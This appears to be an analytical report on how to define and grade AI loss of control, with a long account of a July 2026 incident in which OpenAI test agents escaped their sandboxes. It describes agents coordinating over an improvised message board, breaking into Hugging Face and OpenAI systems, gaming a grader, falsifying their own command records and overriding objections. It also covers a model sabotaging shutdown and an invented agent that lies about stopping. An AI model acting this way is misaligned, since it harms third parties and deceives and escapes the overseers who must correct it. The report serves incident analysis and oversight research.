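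In misuse, a person gets an AI system to do harm. Automation makes this harder to recognise. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of decisions. Those decisions still directed the campaign, so the attackers had control, while Anthropic did not until it banned their accounts. If the agents had moved on to victims that nobody had chosen, the campaign would have been both misuse and loss of control. Reports often fail to distinguish the two. Furze's *Rogue AI* lists among its rogue agents a swarm that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region. If somebody was directing the swarm, the theft was misuse and the agents were not rogue.

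Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of these notions to separate from loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises it as the possibility that the economy, culture and states could each drift away from what people want, under their own incentives, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer the Soviet Union as a parallel. Citizens first gave up property and free speech to the party, and so lost control *to* the system. The system then came to be run mainly for its own preservation, in ways that none of its participants fully controlled, so people also lost control *of* it, without any single moment at which control failed.

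People might come to depend so heavily on AI systems that they couldn't switch them off without serious harm, even if every off switch worked. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain, while *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes it. Including it seems right if a society has become unable to switch its systems off, but not if it merely prefers to keep them on. These conditions would be very hard to tell apart in a real society, partly because people who depend on something tend to say they prefer it.

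### Sourbut's four types

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts events by what the AI system does into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. When Sourbut wrote in October 2026, the first two had already happened and the last two were still hypothetical. Sourbut worries that people who don't distinguish these types will overreact to some events and be complacent about others.

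Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by tricking people. Human criminals have done this for decades. Sourbut estimates that cybercrime and similar activity cause trillions of dollars of damage a year, but calls the problem largely manageable because defenders keep finding and repairing flaws. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to confine the AI system. One event can involve both, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did.

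Full escape would presumably leave a model running on computers that its developer can't reach, so the developer could no longer shut it down. An AI system acting as an insider infiltrator would not need to escape, because it would misuse the trust and access that an organisation had given it, perhaps while doing its ordinary work well.

The types are useful because an observer can often apply them without determining what the model was trying to do, and Sourbut sets aside the question of why AI systems go rogue. But they describe how control is lost, and the same type of loss can lead to very different situations. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox can be back under control within minutes if an engineer notices. An infiltrator might never cross a technical barrier, and the organisation using it could go years without knowing anything was wrong.

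### Who or what undermines control

Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines people's control and passive when people stop overseeing it. Active loss of control need not be intentional, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The agent that went on deleting emails may have undermined control without aiming to. The pharmacy case fits neither description well, because the agent did not undermine anyone's control and the pharmacist kept checking a screen that showed the wrong information.

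*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead distinguishes adversarial from accidental cases. In an adversarial case, an advanced system seeks to undermine human control. Accidental cases result from how systems and institutions are arranged. Besides gradual disempowerment, the paper gives two examples that involve many agents. Agents may interact too fast for people to step in when something fails, or they may begin to coordinate without anyone having planned it and compete for a resource such as energy or ready cash until it runs out.

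The paper recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases and escalation for adversarial ones. Circuit breakers are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. They work in accidental cases because the trouble stops once they break the link between the systems. In escalation, officials authorise stronger measures step by step and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an intelligent adversary adapts and might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines.

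Both responses have three classes of severity. The lowest includes automatic kill switches for an accident and closer monitoring for an adversary. In the highest, the paper's options for an adversarial system that threatens human survival include shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage.

To use the scheme, responders have to know which kind of case they face, and in the first hours they may not. The distinction depends on intention, which is hard to establish in an AI system, and the paper largely leaves out detection and verification. Suppose a group of trading agents drains a market. Resetting the circuit breaker after an hour is sensible if this was an accident, but it lets the agents start again if they were working against their operators. Tripping the breaker at once and delaying the reset until somebody has investigated would be reasonable in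 both cases, though it gives up some of the speed that makes circuit breakers attractive.

Barrett and colleagues also mention a distinction by pace. A decisive loss of control is quick and overt, while an accumulative one builds up through many small weaknesses until something triggers it, at which point it may look like a decisive one.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, grade loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system from doing more damage and the harmful process it has already started. Interrupting the harm doesn't require reversing it, and they compare it to halting a row of dominoes partway through its fall.

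To find out where writers place loss of control on these axes, Stix and colleagues searched the 130 works in their review for scenarios with a detailed story or argument about how the outcome came about. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and twelve of those were specific enough for the team to estimate their economic cost. Four of the twelve ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. For half of the twelve, the team found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the rest they made rough calculations.

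They used economic cost as a proxy for severity because disasters that hurt more people more badly tend to cost more. They used it for persistence as well, because harm that takes longer to stop has longer to add up. Each axis runs from 0, set at a loss of $1, to 100, set at $550 trillion, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 million scores about 41, and every tenfold increase adds nearly 7 points.

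The taxonomy has three grades. **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Stix and colleagues cite a RAND scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports before people take the systems offline. **Strict loss of control** covers permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. Eight of the twelve scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

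The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how much damage makes an incident a national-level event. Stix and colleagues took the highest economic threshold in that exercise, $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the incident could therefore be a national-level event by the department's standard but only a Deviation by Apollo's.

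Stix and colleagues call the axes arbitrary. The choice of units matters little, since a different scale would leave the events in the same order and the $1.4 billion line in the same place. More seriously, they used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence in every scenario, because the literature said too little about persistence to estimate it separately. Each of the twelve points must therefore have the same score on both axes, so the second axis adds no information. A nuisance program that nobody can eradicate should score low on severity and high on persistence, but the method as applied can't produce that result. They acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent and invite others to improve the method.

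They also infer from the scenarios that "loss of control" does not cover Deviations, since none of the twelve was that small. This is weak evidence about what the term means, because they selected works that consider the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about those tend to describe catastrophes. The least costly scenario cost about $30 billion, so the twelve would also fit a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion. Their other, better argument is that the European code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and an unwanted online purchase could hardly have one.

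Extinction is easy to price in this method, as Stix and colleagues note, so it may be overrepresented among the concrete scenarios. But people could also permanently lose control and survive, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows. This outcome would not be Bounded, because nobody could end it. It might count as Strict, the top grade, since Stix and colleagues draw that boundary at existential catastrophe, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Yet its economic cost could be low, or even negative if the AI systems ran a productive economy. Its grade would depend on its persistence, which the method does not measure separately.

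Near misses may be overlooked in the lowest grade, Deviations. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about AI risk, reports that METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions in a May 2026 assessment. In one, an OpenAI model tried to hack METR's own infrastructure. Unless one of these incidents cost more than $1.4 billion, all 44 are Deviations, the same grade as an agent buying the wrong groceries. Stix and colleagues concede that some contained events may be "canaries in the coal mine" and that it can be hard to say when control was lost, but they set Deviations aside for the rest of their report.

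### IST's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), used a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They begin with seven indicators, kinds of behaviour that would be worrying if they occurred: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (the fault of the agent that ran past the coin) and behaviour that drifts over time. They call a documented occurrence of one of these an indication. They write of five warning levels but list six, numbered 0 to 5, perhaps because Level 0 is normal operation.

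| Level | What has been observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that indications are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
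| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems able to operate outside intended limits while undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system autonomously pursuing misaligned objectives, with effects that cascade through other systems |

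In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Because this happened in a laboratory, on its own it supports only Level 1. A much milder episode in a product that people use could justify Level 2.

The levels mostly describe the general situation, as a terrorism threat level does, and phrases like "widespread production incidents" make little sense for a single event. But Levels 3 and 4 also mention what happens in one system or one case. Level 4 lists its first four conditions separated by semicolons, so it is unclear whether one of them is enough or all four must hold.

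The ambiguity already mattered in August 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. It identified deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition in the UK agent that pressed the maintainer to accept malicious code. Two such indicators in the same system seem to be enough for Level 3, and three in a single case might be enough for Level 4. Level 2 is easier to defend if the institute was judging the overall situation, or if it gave weight to the agent's taking part in a test. However, its stated reason was that the incidents had gone beyond testing and converged on one indicator.

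The indicators are also broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, and they cite an analysis that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. If ordinary bad code is a sign of losing control, such signs have been widespread in deployed software for years, and the scale is hardly useful for detecting anything new.

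### Two invented events on both scales

In the first invented event, an AI agent balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. A faulty data feed leads it to disconnect several power stations. Engineers switch the agent off within ten minutes, but restoring power takes two days, and the blackout costs $3 billion.

On Apollo's scale, $3 billion gives a severity score of about 64, just over the threshold of 62. Persistence should be judged separately, and a fair assessor might give it a middling score, because the agent was easy to stop but the blackout was not. Apollo's method instead uses the $3 billion figure again for persistence, which gives another 64, so the event is classified as Bounded loss of control.

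An assessor using IST's scale first looks for indicators. The agent deceived nobody, acquired nothing and did not resist being switched off. It pursued the right goal using incorrect data. Strictly, there are no indicators, so the blackout would not change the level. An assessor who counted any serious failure in production as an isolated incident would reach Level 2. The $3 billion is measurable harm, which appears under Level 4, but the other Level 4 conditions are not met.

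In the second event, a university uses an agent to run simulations. The agent takes more computing time than its permissions allow. When an administrator tells it to stop, it reports that it has stopped but keeps a process running under another name. Three weeks later the administrator notices the bill and shuts everything down. The computing and the staff time come to $40,000.

That sum scores about 31 on Apollo's severity axis. Persistence also scores 31, although the agent carried on for three weeks after being ordered to stop. The event is a Deviation, far below the line. On IST's scale, the case has three indicators, because the agent acquired resources without authorisation, deceived its operator and avoided a shutdown. The agent also concealed its actions, and there was measurable harm, so the case is at least Level 3. It is Level 4 if meeting any one of that level's conditions is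 enough, but stays at Level 3 if incidents must also be widespread.

The two scales rank the events in opposite orders. Apollo's grades measure how much damage was done, which a government needs to know when deciding whom to alert urgently. IST's levels better identify behaviour that might be repeated in a more important setting. A register that recorded only Apollo's grade would group the university's agent with Operator's unwanted purchase, and the agent's developer might never learn that the model had lied about stopping.

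## The July 2026 incident: what the OpenAI agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public.

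Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They reconstructed events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

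### The first message board, May to early July

The sandboxes had access to a shared store of software packages, so that agents could install the tools they needed. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials for the store, so they did not have to break into anything to do this.

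By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access around then. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store through a previously unknown flaw. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

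The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the store late on 4 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the messages. (The technical report dates the rebuild to 6 July, while the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists it under 8 July.) Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Some of their colleagues had known about the board since May.

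### The attack on Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July

Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC on 8 July. Some of them set up a new message board that afternoon. At about 23:00 another agent started a second board, which most agents went on to use. This agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

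Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags because it did not check whether the agents had used the intended flaw, although the published paper on ExploitGym describes such a check. The agents' instructions said that they would fail if they used any other route, so the agents spent most of the following days trying to get round a check that did not exist.

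On 9 July the agents gained control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and began using it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. By about 16:00 one of them could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

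The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. One agent altered private source code, but the change never reached a product.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. These agents had already looked for a way round their tasks, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched never posted on the board. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would attack a third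 party's systems in other circumstances.

The attack slowed partly by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI learned only a week later that its agents had been involved. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings.

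### OpenAI's own cluster, and the disclosures

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

Meanwhile, agents in OpenAI's tests had turned to the company's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of connected machines. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Some of the agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming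 Astra. These agents had regained administrator access to the package store by using material that earlier agents had left there, which remained after the earlier runs were ended.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its systems, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July and later said that the incident had not affected its customers' data.

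OpenAI gave few details at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack at a press event on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, three weeks before the company's full report. Forlini notes that even the full report leaves out the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents.

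### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, a second agent with the same impossible task arrived on the board. It had a much larger reasoning budget, so PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The second agent also called itself PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI had the researchers redact. It reasoned that it should delegate, and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the second agent.

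The agents made up rules as they went along. An agent could ask the others to hold off using a shared resource, or veto a plan. Sometimes this worked well, as when the agent in charge of a shared file went quiet and another announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. On another occasion, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

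Some of the board's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer tried something that might crash it, promised to report back and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Agents also asked a peer that still had a very large budget to end its run early so that they could learn about the grader. It hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

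The agents used words like "sacrifice" and "altruistic" in their reasoning about such experiments. Many may have volunteered partly because they had little to lose, since they had already seen the flag by an illegitimate route and assumed that the grader would fail them for it. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate in other settings, which may have contributed. But some agents gave up what they believed was a real chance of success to help agents with different tasks.

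The agents also tried to falsify their own records to fool the grader. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, parts of the record of a command or its result are false. All the cases found were small, obvious tests. The researchers saw little reasoning about deceiving people, though one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description.

Some agents refused to take part. According to OpenAI, one saw that others were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and declined. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found in the hacked Modal application. A peer vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email seems to be the one that had supplied the Hugging Face credentials,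 so it evidently did not object to breaking into the company's servers.

Such objections rarely limited what the agents did. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but it resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so.

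### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. The researchers looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were for about 30.

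OpenAI's blog post of the same day is closer than its technical report to the researchers' view. The post still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they assumed about the grader.

The researchers' explanation is more convincing, because agents that were only looking for answers would have had little reason to continue. Their percentages are less reliable, because an AI model sorted the motives, the researchers had no time to check its work carefully, and an agent might read another's records for either purpose. Some agents had no clear plan and were looking for anything useful. The motive matters for prevention, since keeping answers off the internet would not stop an agent that is trying to fool its grader.

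### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's blog post names four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persisting on tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

Evidence of the agents' persistence comes from the tasks they discussed on the message board. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 22% of tasks made up 93% of those discussed. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. If so, models must have been getting credit for some impossible tasks by other routes, which OpenAI's grader would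 not have noticed.

Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, using a page that had no way to set it. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that such out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common as the run went on. The model also trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. It may therefore have already had these habits when it started ExploitGym.

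OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. It had not applied its product protections to these tests and was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, running the models with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal. OpenAI concedes that it also responded poorly to early warnings, some of which should have led it to act sooner.

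The scale of the July attack may have been unusual, but the behaviour behind it was not. According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents with impossible tasks had started a message board in May, during ordinary training, and after the rebuild in July they started another in about a day. This makes it hard to accept the technical report's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents.

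### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include the events of May, the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster or the company's response, so OpenAI is the main source for those. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

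OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

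A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted to LessWrong, an online forum, praised the researchers' work but argued that the investigation was not truly independent, because the researchers' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. This is a fair criticism of the investigation's terms. The report includes much that is awkward for OpenAI, but readers have to rely on the researchers' account of what was redacted.

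Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was malicious. The researchers did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the number of attackers, which depends on the model's classification, and claims about motives are the least reliable.

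Agreement between the two reports is only limited confirmation, because OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on the researchers' findings in its own. Hugging Face's July account is a better check on what the agents reached at Hugging Face. Forlini describes it as containing code and evidence from the company's own systems.

### Other containment failures that summer

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's models had got out through a misconfigured internet connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers.

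OpenAI also faced questions about incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said these were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

Sandbox escapes had happened before that summer. Some were among the incidents METR catalogued in May, and its assessment covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

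## Does unauthorised action by many agents count as loss of control?

On 7 September 2026, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was not the first time that "control over AI agents has been lost". He was talking about a German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Twelve days before Regnier's statement, OpenAI had called the attack on Hugging Face a warning about the "possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests that it did not think any had happened yet.

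The argument that OpenAI did lose control in July goes like this:

1. The agents acted outside their permissions.
2. No person directed them to.
3. OpenAI did not know what they were doing, so it could not correct them.
4. If agents act outside their permissions, without direction, and the people responsible cannot correct them, those people have lost control.

### Permission and direction

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, and they did neither. No prompt could have authorised an attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no right to permit one. The test did tell the agents to hack, and outsiders cannot check exactly what it allowed because OpenAI has not published the prompt, but this would matter more if the agents had stayed in the sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* likewise says that OpenAI had told the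 models to hack but not to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI describes the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but its staff chose the task, left the safeguards off and trained the models in exercises that rewarded going out of bounds. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, treats the incident as agents leaving their authorised scope while still pursuing the objective OpenAI had set. So OpenAI chose the goal and the agents chose the means, as agents do when they work properly, but nobody at the company would have approved these means. The means may still have been predictable, as California's attorney general argues, but that would not mean OpenAI directed the agents to use them.

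These two premises are well supported, but they prove little. Operator also exceeded its permissions without anyone telling it to when it made an unwanted purchase, and few people would call that a loss of control. The argument depends much more on what OpenAI could have done.

### Whether OpenAI could correct agents it did not know about

In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), fifteen state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI did not know its agents had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. This fits what OpenAI has said about the attack itself, but not the weeks before it, when some of its staff had seen the message board but did not understand what it meant.

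Suppose that between 8 and 19 July nobody with the power to stop the runs understood what was happening. One view is that OpenAI still had control, because the models were running on its own computers and staff could have ended the runs at any moment. On this view, the ability to stop the runs counts as control even if nobody uses it.

But nobody would say that a driver who has fallen asleep on a motorway is in control of her car. The brakes work, and the car would stop if she pressed the pedal, but she is in no position to press it when she needs to. If the car stays in its lane for half a minute, it does so by luck.

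Unlike the sleeping driver, who cannot decide to wake up, OpenAI could have looked. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even if the estimate is right, it shows only that OpenAI could easily have had control, which makes the company more to blame but does not mean it was in control.

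OpenAI's remedies suggest that it sees the gap in the same place. It could already end the runs, and it has added automatic alerts and clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Verma (2026) argues more generally, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

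Ignorance was only part of the problem. Responders intervened in early July, but agents were soon back on the internet. The mass stop on 12 July slowed the attack, but nobody has explained it, so it is hard to attribute to anyone's control.

The fourth premise needs a limit, because if harm without the operator's knowledge were enough, every undetected software bug would be a loss of control. The July agents differed from a bug because they found new routes after people had closed the old ones, whereas a bug stays the same until somebody fixes it. If the premise covers only systems that adapt in this way, the argument works. OpenAI had lost control of part of its own testing from 8 July until responders began stopping the runs on 19 July, although it could have regained control within hours at any point if it had known.

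### The case for no

People did stop the agents, but that shows only that the loss of control was temporary, not that it never happened. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, before OpenAI knew of the attack. By the time OpenAI acted six days later, other agents had administrator control of one of its research clusters. Some definitions of loss of control cover only losses that are permanent or nearly so, which would exclude this incident.

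Another objection is that the harm was small. Recorded Future notes that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or published software, and that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. This is a good reason not to call the attack a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence of control. Hugging Face's defences deserve some credit, since most of the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered belonged to failed attempts. But the harm also stayed small because the agents were looking for information about a grader and had little use for anything else. An agent with administrator access that does little harm because its aim lies elsewhere is still not under anyone's control.

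OpenAI had also left safeguards off. In its later experiments, agents attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with the software and instructions from its products. All the incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology examined that summer involved disabled safety classifiers, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet. The July attack is therefore poor evidence of how often people lose control of agents in ordinary products. But these conditions will recur, because developers have to test a model with fewer restrictions to learn the most it can do.

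Recorded Future objects that this was a failure of governance and does not show AI systems forming an independent, malicious objective. The outside investigators found that most of the attackers were trying to pass a test, which supports the point about motive. But none of the definitions of loss of control compared earlier requires a malicious objective, and bad governance can cause a loss of control just as bad maintenance can cause a plane crash. Recorded Future also rejects the idea that the attack was a harmless laboratory accident. Its emphasis on governance is useful in practice because a company can fix its monitoring much sooner than anyone can fix alignment.

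### The definitions and scales applied

The definitions differ on five questions: whose control matters, whether people can regain it, whether there must be harm, how capable the system must be, and whether failed oversight is enough. Capability makes little difference here, because the agents ran on some of the most advanced models. Whether their actions count as loss of control depends largely on the other four questions.

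| Definition or scale | Result for the July attack | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Not met | Recovery: OpenAI could end the runs within hours |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Not met | Recovery: the path was clear once OpenAI knew |
| RAND | Arguable | Oversight failed, but the consequences may not have been "potentially catastrophic" |
| IST's definition | Arguable | Whose control: OpenAI, as operator, was unable to constrain the agents only if not knowing counts as inability |
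| Uuk and colleagues | Met | Whose control: the developer neither predicted nor steered the agents |
| EU code of practice | Probably met | Oversight: OpenAI could shut the model down but not reliably direct it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Met, on the natural reading | Exceeding the intended scope is enough |
| California's SB 53 | Not met | Harm: no reported death or injury |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Wording met, but outside the framework's scope | Harm: far below 50 deaths or $1 billion |
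| Apollo's three degrees | Deviation, the lowest | Harm: cost probably below $1.4 billion |
| IST's warning levels | Level 2 in August, at least Level 3 on later evidence | Number of indicators in one case |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Outside its scope | Recovery was not "extremely costly" |

OpenAI's costs don't contradict the first row, because ending the runs themselves cost little. To prevent another incident, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It describes the cost of these measures as significant.

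No source gives a total cost for the attack. Even $100 million would score 54 on Apollo's scale, below the 62 that separates a Deviation from a Bounded loss of control. Apollo describes Deviations as easy to contain, which fits poorly with agents that spent days inside another company's systems without their operator knowing.

The Institute for Security and Technology chose Level 2 on 6 August, when it had identified two indicators in the OpenAI agents' conduct: acquiring resources without authorisation and pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended. The reports of 26 August added a third, deception, because agents had falsified records of their own commands to fool the grader. The combined evidence is enough for Level 3 and perhaps Level 4.

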